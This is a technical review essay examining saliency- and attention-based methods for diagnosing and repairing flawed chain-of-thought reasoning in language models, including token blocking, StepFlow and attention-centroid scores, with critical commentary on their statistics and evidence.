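In the study of nine prompts, bad reasoning was associated with weak information flow from the question. *Focus on Your Question!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), published seven months earlier, reports a similar pattern in questions that a model gets right when it answers directly but wrong when it reasons first. Such questions made up 37% of an open-weight model's wrong chain-of-thought answers on commonsense benchmarks, and 33% of a closed model's. For example, when asked "What kind of status is the bald eagle given?", the model could answer "protection" directly, but when it reasoned first, it described the eagle as a symbol of America and chose "america".

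Li and colleagues used the integrated score of Hao and colleagues to measure how much information flowed from question to reasoning in two models with 13 billion parameters. To get a good chain of thought to compare with each bad one, they gave the model the right answer to the same question as a hint. Less information flowed from the question in the bad chains, and the gap was largest around layer 15. The hint itself might have caused the gap, but adding hints to questions the model already got right changed the flow less.

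They then tried to restore the missing flow in two ways. While the model wrote its reasoning, they favoured candidate words that attended strongly to the question in layer 15. Before it answered, they moved the question to after the reasoning. Together the changes raised Llama2-13B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 60.4% to 65.3%. Moving the question, which requires no attention scores, reached 63.7% on its own, slightly more than the 63.0% from favouring certain words. So the model seems to lose track of the question, but accuracy can be improved without using attention scores.

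### A number from the wrong problem

Yan and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which text influences the reasoning too much. They used in-context learning (few-shot prompting), where solved examples, or demonstrations, show the model how to lay out its reasoning. Details from these examples can leak into the answer.

In one GSM8K problem, Mary has 6 jars of sprinkles, each jar decorates 8 cupcakes, and a pan holds 12 cupcakes. She can therefore fill 4 pans. Llama-3-8B got this right when the problem followed a worked example about a budget for bicycle parts. After another example, in which each jar holds 160 quarters, it multiplied 6 by 160 instead of by 8 and answered 10 pans.

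The choice of example matters a lot for individual questions, even when it barely changes the overall score. Yan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems 45 times, each time with a different worked example. Accuracy averaged 67.7%, and only 4.02 points separated the best example from the worst. Yet the model got only 146 problems right every time and 52 wrong every time, while the outcome of the other 85% depended on the example.

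### Tokens that take in little from their surroundings

Yuan and colleagues computed saliency only where the answer appears, but Yan and colleagues compute it for every token the model writes. They do this because an example mostly affects the answer indirectly, by changing the reasoning that leads to it. They pool the attention heads of each layer as Wang and colleagues did.

As attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, the vector for "160" might come to represent the number of quarters in a jar. In the sprinkles problem, saliency maps showed no notable flow of information into "160" during the first 14 layers. In layer 15, the token still strongly influenced the model's next word, which was "160" instead of the correct "8". Yan and colleagues conclude that tokens are distracting when they take in little context but directly influence the prediction.

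The researchers show three more cases. In the two that the model got right, the influential example tokens had taken in information from other tokens by the seventh or eighth layer. In the third, which the model got wrong, the influential token was "<<", which opens a calculation in GSM8K solutions, and the model wrote a minus sign instead of a plus. The information flow looked the same as in the sprinkles problem, but they could not say what the token had contributed.

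### A check on 180 errors

To find out how often this happens, Yan and colleagues collected 347 problems that Llama-3-8B had solved with more than 90% of the 45 examples, but not all of them. They paired each problem with an example with which the model had failed. Since the model can usually solve these problems, the example is a likely cause of the failure. They sorted 180 of these failures by type, then chose ten of each type at random and inspected their saliency maps.

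| Type of error | Number among the 180 | Inspected closely | Distracting token behind the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information copied from the example | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong calculation or wrong reasoning step | 98 | 20 | 17 |
| Endlessly repeated output | 65 | 10 | about 2 |

The researchers estimate that distraction caused about 60% of the errors. Weighting the rates in the table by group size gives 63%, so the estimate follows from their data, but it is based on only 40 close inspections. For the middle group, the 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 20 is about 64% to 95%.

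A bigger problem is that all 180 cases are errors. Yan and colleagues don't report how often the pattern occurs when the answer is right, which one would need to know to use it as a sign of bad reasoning. They also note that these tokens do not always affect the output. The people inspecting the maps knew that each answer was wrong, which may have made it easier to find a token to blame.

In some of these errors, the model reasons correctly but then adds text that spoils the result. In the published example of copied information, the model correctly calculates that four schools sent 48 people, then adds a sentence from the demonstration: "It took Ivanka and Woody 39 months to write their books." In the example of repeated output, it correctly arrives at 100 barrels of wine and then keeps repeating "205 mph. 100 barrels." Repetition is the largest of the researchers' four categories, so a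 sizeable share of the traces counted as wrong may contain sound reasoning.

### The aggregation coefficient and its threshold

Computing saliency for every output token is too slow for routine use. Yan and colleagues therefore replace it with a measure based on attention weights alone, which the model computes anyway. For token i of an example, in layer l, the aggregation coefficient is the attention that the token gives to itself, averaged over the H heads:

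α(i, l) = (1 / H) · Σ A(i, i), summed over the heads of layer l

A token's attention weights add up to 1, so the more it gives to itself, the less it can take from others. A high coefficient therefore means that the token gathers little. The method flags the token if α is greater than the threshold

τ = λ / i

where i is the token's position within its example and λ is a constant, set to 1 in the main experiments. The threshold falls with position because later tokens have more tokens to attend to. The fifth token can spread its attention over five tokens including itself, so an equal share is 0.2. For the hundredth token it is 0.01. With λ = 1, the method flags tokens that give themselves more than an equal share. Xu and colleagues, who use the method as a baseline for their own intervention, StepFlow, describe the threshold as λ multiplied by the position. This is presumably a slip, since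 with λ = 1 the threshold would never be below 1 and no token could exceed it.

In each layer, the method then zeroes every head's attention from the output token to the flagged tokens. It exempts the first token of the prompt because models often give this token a large share of attention whatever it is, a behaviour known as an attention sink, and blocking it could disrupt the model.

The equal share is a low threshold late in an example. Suppose the hundredth token gives 70% of its attention to the first token, 2% to itself and 28% to the 98 tokens in between. The method flags it because 2% exceeds the equal share of 1%, even though the token gives those 98 tokens 14 times as much attention as it gives itself. The position count also restarts with each example, while attention can reach back into earlier examples. If the first example has 150 tokens, the tenth token of the second can attend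 to 160 tokens. An equal share is then about 0.006, but the threshold is 0.1, so the rule is much less likely to flag tokens in later examples.

The coefficient also covers only one layer at a time. A token that received a lot of information from its context in layer 7 may attend mostly to itself in layer 29 and be flagged there, even though it would count as harmless based on saliency maps.

A more basic limit is that the coefficient can't tell sound reasoning from flawed. Because of the causal mask, an example token's coefficient is fixed before the model reaches the question. With the same examples, the method therefore flags the same tokens for every question, whether or not the model answers it correctly. The output's attention to the flagged tokens does vary from trace to trace, but the researchers block that attention rather than turn it into a score.

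With one GSM8K example, the method flags 15.8% of the example's tokens for Llama-3-8B and 26.8% for Mistral-7B. The most common ones for Llama-3-8B are "=" (9.4% of flagged tokens) and "<<" (8.3%). Yan and colleagues see this as confirmation, since symbols and numbers often interfered in the cases they inspected. But GSM8K solutions write every calculation in the form <<5\*160=800>>, so these symbols are common in the examples. Without knowing what share of all example tokens they make up, it is hard to tell whether the method flags them more often than other tokens.

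### Raw attention in place of saliency

Yan and colleagues justify the switch from saliency to attention in an appendix, where they plot both measures side by side for a few right and wrong cases. The plots look very similar, and they conclude that attention can serve as an approximate substitute. They also argue that because saliency is the product of attention and a gradient, a high saliency score often comes with a high attention weight.

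The converse is less reliable, and the first token of a prompt is the typical exception. The researchers set its attention to zero before plotting so that it would not dominate the plots, but this removes the token for which the two measures probably differ most.

A visual comparison like this can show that the measures sometimes agree, and could have revealed an obvious mismatch, but it can't show how often they agree or whether they agree equally well for right and wrong answers, especially since the researchers chose layers where the pattern was pronounced. A rank correlation over all tokens, layers and cases would have answered both questions. The plots also compare attention between different tokens, while the coefficient uses a token's attention to itself. Another set of plots, for three cases, is more relevant. In these, the flagged tokens include the ones that saliency had identified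 as the cause of the error.

Earlier work has found problems with visual evidence of this kind. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular methods for image models produced maps that did not depend on the model or on how the data were generated, a flaw that visual inspection alone could miss. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which surveys saliency maps in reinforcement learning, criticises interpretations that no experiment could refute, such as the claim that a game-playing system "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Unlike those interpretations, the claim about distracting tokens can be tested. If it is true, blocking those tokens should improve the answers.

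### Effect on accuracy

Yan and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks with four examples per prompt. AQuA has 254 multiple-choice algebra problems. The last three tasks in the table are working out dates, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, and joining the last letters of words. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first without and then with the intervention.

| Benchmark | GPT2-XL | GPT-Neo | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
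|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 22.44 → 28.74 | 22.83 → 36.22 | 40.94 → 46.85 | 66.14 → 66.53 |
| GSM8K | 2.27 → 2.88 | 1.59 → 2.50 | 70.32 → 71.24 | 91.28 → 91.28 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.54 → 16.63 | 22.69 → 23.26 | 71.17 → 74.28 | 77.31 → 78.62 |
| Dates | 2.0 → 2.0 | 3.2 → 3.6 | 64.0 → 65.6 | 87.6 → 88.0 |
| Sport | 55.2 → 55.2 | 54.4 → 55.2 | 95.6 → 96.0 | 97.2 → 98.0 |
| Last letters | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 58.67 → 62.00 | 84.00 → 85.33 |

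Accuracy rises in 19 of the 24 comparisons and never falls. The average gain is 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 0.7 for Llama-3-70B. On AQuA, Llama-3-8B gains 5.91 points, or 15 more correct answers. That gain would be statistically significant if no more than 58 answers changed between right and wrong. GPT-Neo gains 34 correct answers, but it solves only 2.5% of GSM8K, so it has probably not become much better at algebra. It seems more likely that it changed how it picks among the five options, although its accuracy of 36% is well above chance.

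Further GSM8K runs with one to six examples gave average gains of 1.5 to 1.8 points for Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The gains averaged 1.9 points when a program chose examples similar to the question and 1.4 points when it chose them at random. This is consistent with distraction, since numbers from a similar problem are easier to confuse with those in the question.

The researchers also applied the intervention to the 347 failures and to the 146 problems that the model always solved. It fixed a notable share of the failures and left results on the other group almost unchanged. Blocking all attention from the output to the example also fixed many failures, but it broke many previously correct answers and made the model answer without reasoning first more often. Blocking selected tokens is therefore better than blocking everything. The gain on the failures is harder to interpret,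 because accuracy there starts near zero by construction and almost any disturbance could make some answers correct. The study has no control that blocks an equal number of randomly chosen tokens, which would have tested whether the selection matters.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that worked examples no longer improved mathematical reasoning in stronger models such as Qwen2.5-72B, though they still helped weaker or older ones such as LLaMA2-7B. The stronger models largely ignored the examples, and replacing half of an example's words with "XXX" usually made little difference. The examples did improve the format of the answer, which made it easier for the grading program to find. Some of the gains from blocking tokens may also come from easier grading, since a model that no longer copies the sentence about Ivanka and Woody gets credit for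 reasoning that was already right.

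## Comparing whole steps in long reasoning traces

A model can also fail to use results it has already derived. In one problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a model correctly worked out four terms: 300 cos θ, −468 sin θ, 24 cos θ and 36 sin θ. It left out 36 sin θ when adding them, so it tried to maximize 324 cos θ − 468 sin θ and answered 593 instead of 540.

In a paper presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, Xu and colleagues argue that many errors in long traces arise this way. They study reasoning models, which write a long "thinking" text and then a summary containing the answer. Their diagnostic, Step-Saliency, estimates how much each thinking step and the summary draw on earlier text.

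### From token pairs to steps

Token-by-token saliency maps are readable for short school problems, but Xu and colleagues let their models write up to 32,768 tokens. Even a 10,000-token trace has about 50 million token pairs per layer after averaging over heads. On a screen 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel would cover 100 pairs. The scores are also noisy, and any difference between a right and a wrong trace is spread in small amounts over many tokens.

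They therefore split the thinking into steps, mostly at line breaks and sentence-ending punctuation, so a step is closer to a sentence than to a complete inference. A typical trace has 50 to 200 steps, and a map of 100 steps has only about 5,000 blocks.

The calculation starts with the usual saliency score, averaged over the heads of a layer, but uses a separate loss for each token. I(t, k) is the score that links token t to an earlier token k. The paper's formula pairs the loss for token t with the attention weights of token t. Taken literally, this makes the gradient always zero, because the model predicts token t before processing it. The attention weight presumably belongs to the position where the model predicts token t.

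Next, they divide each score by the total for that token, so that the scores become shares that sum to 1:

s(t, k) = I(t, k) / Σ I(t, k′), summed over all earlier tokens k′

This corrects for the small gradients of confident predictions, but it also makes every token count equally. A predictable "the" with almost no saliency influences the map as much as the number that decides the answer.

Finally, they average the shares over all pairs of a token in segment j and a token in segment i, where a segment is the question, a step or the summary:

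M(j, i) = (1 / (|j| · |i|)) · Σ s(t, k), summed over t in j and k in i

Two numbers summarize each layer. Thinking self-intensity is the average of M(i, i) over all thinking steps, and summary self-intensity is M(i, i) for the summary. They measure how much a step, or the summary, draws on its own tokens.

### A toy trace

Suppose a trace has a question of 10 tokens, two steps of 5 tokens each and a summary of 4 tokens. The raw scores for one token in step 2 add up to 0.06 on the question, 0.06 on step 1 and 0.08 on step 2. The total is 0.20, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. If the other tokens in step 2 have the same shares, the block value for each segment is its share divided by its number of tokens. For the question, this is 0.30 / 10 = 0.03.

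The table gives invented average shares for the whole trace, each followed by its block value.

| Tokens in | Question | Step 1 | Step 2 | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 60% → 0.06 | 40% → 0.08 | – | – |
| Step 2 | 30% → 0.03 | 30% → 0.06 | 40% → 0.08 | – |
| Summary | 20% → 0.02 | 30% → 0.06 | 30% → 0.06 | 20% → 0.05 |

Thinking self-intensity is 0.08 (the average of 0.08 and 0.08), and summary self-intensity is 0.05. If the summary's shares were instead 60% for itself, 30% for step 2, and 5% each for step 1 and the question, its self-intensity would triple to 0.15 and its link to step 1 would fall from 0.06 to 0.01.

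Like other averages over token pairs, block values depend on step length. If both steps had 10 tokens instead of 5 and all percentages stayed the same, thinking self-intensity would halve to 0.04.

### Two patterns in wrong traces

Xu and colleagues plot maps and layer-by-layer curves for three models: OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B-Preview and R1-Distill-32B, a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They find two patterns in traces that end in a wrong answer.

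They call the first one Shallow Lock-in. In the early layers of correct traces, a step draws on the question and on several earlier steps. In error traces, most of the saliency stays within the current step and its immediate neighbours, and thinking self-intensity is higher.

Deep Decay appears in the late layers. Saliency on the thinking text fades with depth in all traces, but faster in error traces. The summary of a correct trace still draws on several earlier steps, but in an error trace it draws mostly on itself and the last few steps.

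A weak link is not necessarily a fault, because each token's score counts only what the model reads directly at that position. If step 2 copies a number from the question and step 9 takes it from step 2, step 9 can use the number correctly without any link to the question.

Xu and colleagues write that the patterns reliably separate incorrect from correct traces, but they give no AUROC, threshold or accuracy. They also don't report how many traces the curves are based on or how much the two groups overlap.

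### Trace length

The comparison uses right and wrong traces for the same prompts, which is better than comparing across questions because it removes differences in difficulty. However, Xu and colleagues don't report matching the traces for length, and length alone could produce part of the Deep Decay pattern. If a summary's saliency is spread evenly over 20,000 tokens, each earlier step has a quarter of the block value it would have with 5,000.

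Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* by measuring attention before softmax turns it into shares. They inserted blank filler into finished traces, between a key intermediate result and the answer. Increasing the distance by 40% lowered the answer's attention score for that result by 19.2% in the last layer of Qwen3-8B and by 3.3% in the last full-attention layer of Gemma-4-31B. The reasoning was the same in both versions, so distance alone lowers the score.

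Longer traces are also wrong more often. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from trace length alone, with an AUROC of 0.80 on an arithmetic game and 0.74 on both planning tasks and logic puzzles. This is partly because harder questions lead to longer traces. Lei and colleagues also compared attempts at the same problem, which removes that effect. On programming tasks, accuracy rose with length up to about 15,000 tokens and then fell.

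The effect varies in strength. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, used length to detect flawed reasoning by two other models, and the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60.

Trace length is a less obvious explanation for Shallow Lock-in, since a longer trace spreads saliency over more tokens and should, if anything, lower self-intensity. But shorter steps would raise it. If a model writes many short sentences such as "Wait, that's not right" when its reasoning is going wrong, its thinking self-intensity could rise even if the way it uses earlier text doesn't change. Reporting the share of saliency that stays within a step, without dividing by the step's length, would have removed this ambiguity.

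### Changing the flow while the model writes

Xu and colleagues built StepFlow to test whether the patterns matter. It changes the model's calculations during generation and needs no retraining or gradients. It does not classify traces, so it runs on every trace, good or bad.

The first component, Odds-Equal Bridge, works in the bottom quarter of the layers. While the model is thinking, it guarantees the question a minimum share of attention. While the model writes the summary, it does the same for the thinking text. The minimum is

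min(√(|B| / (|B| + |S|)), 0.15)

where |B| is the number of tokens in the protected text and |S| the number in the text the model is currently writing. In practice it is 15% until the current text is about 43 times as long as the protected text.

Suppose a thinking token gives 3% of its attention to the question, 87% to the thinking text and 10% to everything else. The bridge multiplies every weight on the question by 5, which raises their total to 15%, and scales down the weights on the thinking text by a common factor so that they total 75%. Of all the ways to reach these totals, this one changes the attention distribution least, as measured by KL divergence.

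The second component, Step Momentum Injection, works in the top quarter of the layers. At the start of each new step, it averages the value vectors of the previous step, multiplies the result by 0.06 and adds it to the vector of the new step's first token.

These changes only partly match the diagnosis. In Shallow Lock-in, a step attends too little to earlier steps as well as to the question, but the bridge treats the whole thinking text as one group. It scales down the current step and the earlier steps by the same factor, so the balance between them doesn't change. Deep Decay concerns the summary's link to early steps, but the injection passes information only from one thinking step to the next.

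### Accuracy gains

Xu and colleagues tested StepFlow on six benchmarks with five models, running one model at two levels of reasoning effort. StepFlow raised accuracy in all 36 comparisons, by 5.4 points on average. In 35 comparisons, it also beat all five competing methods, including Yan and colleagues' token blocking.

The largest gain was for R1-Distill-32B on AIME25, the 2025 edition of the examination, where accuracy rose from 54.9% to 66.7%. On the 2024 edition, the model gained only 1.9 points. The model attempted each problem 16 times, but each edition has only 30 problems, so a few of them can change the result a lot.

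The published confidence intervals probably understate this uncertainty. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on AIME25, the 95% interval is 58.0% to 66.0% without StepFlow and 65.2% to 73.2% with it. Xu and colleagues write that they resampled problems to obtain these intervals, but 480 independent attempts would give about the same 8-point width. Sixteen attempts at the same problem are not independent, because some problems are much harder than others.

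Both components contributed to the gain for this model. Its accuracy on AIME25 was 62.0% without StepFlow, 64.5% with the bridge alone, 64.0% with the injection alone and 69.2% with both. The gain was 3.4 points on easy programming problems, 13.8 on medium ones and 14.2 on hard ones. This fits the idea that StepFlow helps most with long chains of reasoning, but the model already solved 90.1% of the easy problems, so it had little room to improve there.

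StepFlow makes each token take about a third longer to produce, so Xu and colleagues also compared it with other ways of using extra computation. The table shows R1-Distill-32B's average accuracy on the two AIME editions.

| Method | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1.0× | 63.8% |
| Longer reasoning | about 1.35× | 65.0% |
| StepFlow | about 1.35× | 70.6% |
| Vote of two attempts | about 2.0× | 66.5% |
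| StepFlow, vote of two | about 2.7× | 73.5% |
| Vote of four attempts | about 4.0× | 68.5% |
| Vote of eight attempts | about 8.0× | 70.2% |

At equal computation, StepFlow gained 6.8 points and longer reasoning gained 1.2. It did slightly better than a vote of eight ordinary attempts.

The reported gain of 2.7 points from voting over two attempts is odd. If the program picks one at random when the two disagree, the expected accuracy is the same as for a single attempt. The gain must come from chance or from a way of breaking ties that the paper doesn't describe.

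### Evidence for the diagnosis

Even if a repair improves results, the diagnosed fault may not have caused the errors, because a change to attention affects many things at once. Xu and colleagues call the causal link between the saliency patterns and the gains "suggestive rather than formally proved". They argue that three findings rule out the possibility that any mild disturbance would have helped, but all three are weaker evidence than they seem.

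Of the two components, the bridge did better on AIME25 and the injection did better on science questions and programming, but the difference was only 0.5 points each time.

StepFlow also works best in the layers where the patterns appear. For R1-Distill-32B on AIME25, accuracy was 66.7% when the components covered the bottom and top quarters of the layers, 64.0% with thirds and 62.3% with halves. The wider bands still include the original quarters, so a better test would have applied the components only to the middle layers or swapped their positions. The headline figure of 66.7% is also the best result from the three settings.

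Finally, StepFlow mostly corrects errors in which information gets lost. Xu and colleagues found this by sorting cases that the unmodified model got wrong and StepFlow got right.

| Type of error | R1-Distill-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping or altering an earlier calculation | 38% | 30% |
| Forgetting a premise | 34% | 42% |
| Skipping a step | 18% | 14% |
| Conceptual error | 10% | 14% |

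The first two types make up 72% of the corrections for each model. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that StepFlow corrects such errors at five to seven times the rate of conceptual ones. But these are shares of the corrected cases, and calculating a rate requires knowing how common each type was before correction. If the first two types also made up 72% of the original errors, StepFlow would be no better at correcting them than at correcting the rest.

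The number of cases is also unclear. Xu and colleagues mention 60, but that is the number of problems in the two AIME editions combined, and the models already solved many of them. The 34% for R1-Distill-32B also can't be a share of 60, because 20 out of 60 is 33% and 21 out of 60 is 35%. All eight percentages would fit 50 cases per model, which might be individual attempts. The analysis also leaves out answers that StepFlow changed from right to wrong.

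Xu and colleagues found better evidence that the details matter when they tested how accurately StepFlow needs to locate steps. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 65.2% without StepFlow and 70.3% with it. With step boundaries placed at random, it scored 66.8%, almost the same as with the bridge alone (66.7%). The injection therefore seems to help only at real boundaries, and a general benefit from disturbance would not explain that. The other two models also lost most of their gain when the boundaries were random. The paper's text gives the largest drop from such changes as 2.0 points, but the results show drops of up to 3.8.

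StepFlow also made the saliency patterns in error cases look better, with more saliency on the question and less within the current step. Some of this change is automatic, since forcing attention onto the question tends to raise its saliency even if the answer doesn't improve. It would be more informative to know whether the traces with the worst patterns improved the most, or whether creating those bad patterns in good traces causes errors.

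Lei and colleagues tried to repair lost links differently. In their method, the model periodically restates its key results so that they are close to the text it writes next. This raised R1-Distill-32B's accuracy on the 2025 and 2026 AIME problems from 55.6% to 57.5%, with 1.37 times as many tokens. The gain is much smaller than StepFlow's for similar computation. Either restating results is a weaker repair, or StepFlow helps partly for reasons other than restoring access to earlier results.

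### Wrong reasoning with healthy flow

Xu and colleagues describe two cases that StepFlow could not fix. In one, an AIME problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the model assumed from the start that the rhombus was aligned with the axes and never considered rotating it. Every later step built consistently on this assumption, and the saliency patterns looked healthy throughout.

In the other case, the model dropped an absolute value in step 3, and steps 4 to 6 followed correctly from the wrong constraint. StepFlow made this worse in a sense by preserving the wrong result more reliably.

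A detector based on these patterns would probably pass both traces. It is unclear how common such cases are. In the table, conceptual errors make up 10% to 14% of the errors that StepFlow corrected, even though Xu and colleagues consider this type outside its scope. Conceptual errors could be a much larger share of the errors that remained.

Sun and colleagues found a related problem when they similarly averaged attention between steps. They treated a step as suspect if the model's late layers changed its prediction unusually little or unusually much. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the earlier steps that received the most attention from later steps were more often suspect in flawed traces than in sound ones. This held for mathematics, science and questions that combine several facts. The suspect steps were identified by another score, not by human judgement, but the finding suggests that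 the quality of the earlier step matters as well as how much attention it receives. A detector that combined this measure with three others reached AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.80 across two models and the three subjects.

In one of the repairs that Xu and colleagues present as a success, the printed answer does not match the model's calculation. The question asks for the ratio of two planets' temperatures. With StepFlow, the model calculates 0.833, which is option C, but answers B, which the paper lists as correct. The paper may have printed the options in the wrong order.

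### Tracking dependencies in the text

ARBOR (Li et al., October 2026) also traces how steps depend on earlier ones, but it uses only the text. A language model first classifies each step, for example as deriving a result, opening a hypothesis or checking something. A program then adds the step to a tree that records which earlier result it builds on. The program has the puzzle's rules, so it can check whether the new result follows.

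Unlike saliency, this can detect a strong link to a wrong result. In a game where the player combines four numbers to make 24, 65% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers depended on a step that did not follow from the earlier results, compared with 1% of its right answers. The figures were 79% and 13% on planning tasks, and 35% and 15% on logic puzzles.

Four language-model researchers reviewed a sample of the flagged steps. They confirmed 78% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as unsupported, but only 9% of those flagged by a process reward model, which is trained to grade steps. They confirmed only 32% of the lines of reasoning that ARBOR flagged as abandoned too early.

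Counts of ARBOR's failure types, adjusted for length, separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.95 across the three tasks. Five simpler signals together reached 0.91, and the identity of the task alone reached 0.84. On the logic puzzles alone, the simpler signals reached 0.75 and the failure counts 0.67. These figures are not a fair benchmark for saliency scores, because ARBOR's program can check answers and determine whether a line of reasoning can still succeed.

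Because the method relies on that knowledge, it needs puzzles with a finite set of possible states and answers that a program can check. This excludes mathematical proofs and open-ended questions. Li and colleagues developed and tested the method only on Qwen3 models.

ARBOR can also miss a wrong starting point. Among wrong answers that did not depend on an unsupported step, it found no failure of any kind on the path to the answer in about a third of the planning cases and a fifth of the number game cases. In about four fifths of these traces, the model had misread a clue or the starting position, then reasoned from that misreading in a way that looked sound.

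## How the final answer attends to the reasoning before it

Xu and colleagues found that the final answer text, often a short worked solution, draws less on the early steps in error traces than in correct ones. Other researchers have examined which part of the reasoning each answer token attends to and whether this differs between right and wrong answers.

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) plotted the attention from answer tokens to reasoning tokens in three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some attention heads in the middle layers showed a diagonal path, with the first answer tokens attending to the start of the reasoning and later ones to later parts. A few heads in the earliest layers also attended heavily to the reasoning, but they spread their attention almost evenly over words such as prepositions, so their totals were high mainly because the reasoning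 is long.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning by using activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. They took pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does, and swapped the vectors of the decisive word in the reasoning. In their main example, this moved the model's preference up to about halfway towards the other answer. So the reasoning influences the answer, at least in simple cases like this one.

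But one of the plotted diagonal paths belongs to a wrong answer. The correct simplification was 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model lost the −24 during its reasoning when it wrote "C is 0" without justification. One head in layer 16 attended to the probable source of the error, an earlier remark about a different term, that 0r³ is zero. In the average over all heads, this link was only about a fifth as strong, and most of the attention went to nearby words.

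### The attention centroid

Chen and colleagues turned the diagonal path into a score. They studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, mainly on GSM8K, using attention from the middle-to-late layers. For each answer token, they take its attention weights on the reasoning tokens and rescale them to add up to 1. The attention centroid is the average position of that attention:

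y(i) = Σ (j / T) · p(i, j), summed over all reasoning tokens j

Here p(i, j) is the rescaled share that answer token i gives to reasoning token j, and T is the number of reasoning tokens. A centroid near 0 means the answer token attends to the start of the reasoning, and one near 1 means it attends to the end.

Suppose a trace has four reasoning tokens, at positions 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the answer has three tokens. The shares below are invented.

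| Answer token | Position in the answer | Shares on the four reasoning tokens | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 70%, 20%, 10%, 0% | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.67 | 10%, 30%, 40%, 20% | 0.68 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0%, 10%, 20%, 70% | 0.90 |

The centroid starts at 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.35 and then moves forward to 0.90. Chen and colleagues saw this forward movement in correct solutions, along with repeated attention to a few important places, such as the problem's constraints, the plan and the conclusion. They call the combination "benign self-reading". In most wrong solutions the attention was scattered, and in their examples the centroid stayed in the same region.

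A centroid of 0.5 can mean that a token attends to the middle of the trace or that it divides its attention between the two ends. Rescaling also hides how much attention the reasoning receives in total, so an answer token that gives the reasoning 1% of its attention counts as much as one that gives it 60%.

### Scores that need only attention

Chen and colleagues call their measures of forward movement geometric scores. The first is the Pearson correlation between each answer token's position, x(i), and its centroid, y(i). The second measures how closely the centroids follow the diagonal:

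diagonal score = 1 − √((1 / A) · Σ (y(i) − x(i))²), summed over the A answer tokens

The table applies both to the example above and to two other invented answers.

| Centroids of the three answer tokens | Correlation | Diagonal score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.68, 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.60, 0.58, 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The correlation is perfect for the second answer, although its centroid barely moves, because correlation depends only on how steadily the centroid moves. The diagonal score does detect the lack of movement, but its range is narrow. In a long answer, a centroid that stays in the middle of the trace still scores about 0.71.

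A third score measures how often attention moves forward through the reasoning within short stretches of the answer. For each stretch, it correlates the positions of the answer tokens with the positions of the reasoning tokens that receive most of their attention, and counts the stretches where the correlation exceeds 0.4. The paper sets the length of a stretch to 20% of the reasoning trace. With 2,000 reasoning tokens and 300 answer tokens, a stretch would be 400 tokens, longer than the whole answer, so Chen and colleagues may have meant 20% of the answer.

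### The human annotation

To find out how closely the pattern tracks correctness, three people classified R1-Distill-Llama-8B's solutions to GSM8K problems, first 200 chosen at random and then a set of 50 right and 50 wrong ones. A solution counted only if all three agreed.

| | Random sample | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the pattern | 159 | 48 |
| Correct, without the pattern | 12 | 2 |
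| Wrong, with the pattern | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong, without the pattern | 23 | 46 |
| Disputed | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong answers detected | 23 of 26 (88%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| False alarms among correct answers | 12 of 171 (7%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

The last two rows count a missing pattern as a warning and exclude the disputed cases (two correct, one wrong). In the random sample, 23 of the 35 warnings (66%) were for wrong answers. In the balanced set, 46 of 48 (96%) were, mostly because wrong answers were much more common there. The detection rate in the random sample is based on only 26 wrong answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 96%.

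These rates are very good, but they describe people's judgement of attention patterns, and Chen and colleagues don't report whether the annotators knew which answers were correct. The annotators may well have known, because each category combines correctness with the pattern. An annotator who knows that an answer is wrong may be more likely to call an ambiguous pattern irregular, and the paper gives no rule for how clear the pattern has to be.

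Testing the scores directly would have avoided this problem. Chen and colleagues later scored 1,750 solutions for each model and training set, already knowing which were right, but they report no AUROC. Their averaged attention maps don't settle the question either, because they cover only correct solutions. The diagonal band in these maps is broader and less regular on the harder problems of MATH500.

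Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of certainty, meaning that the model has settled on one solution and writes it out in order. The failure they describe in most detail fits this interpretation. In a problem about coloured cubes, the model wavered between 22 and 35 cubes, partly because the wording was ambiguous. It settled on 35, the right answer, reasoning that the problem "probably wants me to use all the steps". The text after the reasoning returned to the other reading of the problem and was wrong, and the centroid moved back and forth within one region. They consider such mismatches rare, although in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 434 of 697 wrong answers could not be derived from the visible reasoning.

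If the pattern reflects the model's certainty, it probably won't reveal mistakes the model makes confidently, such as the lost −24 in the algebra problem. An answer that restates a flawed solution in order will produce roughly the same diagonal as one that restates a sound solution.

### Scores that need another model's labels

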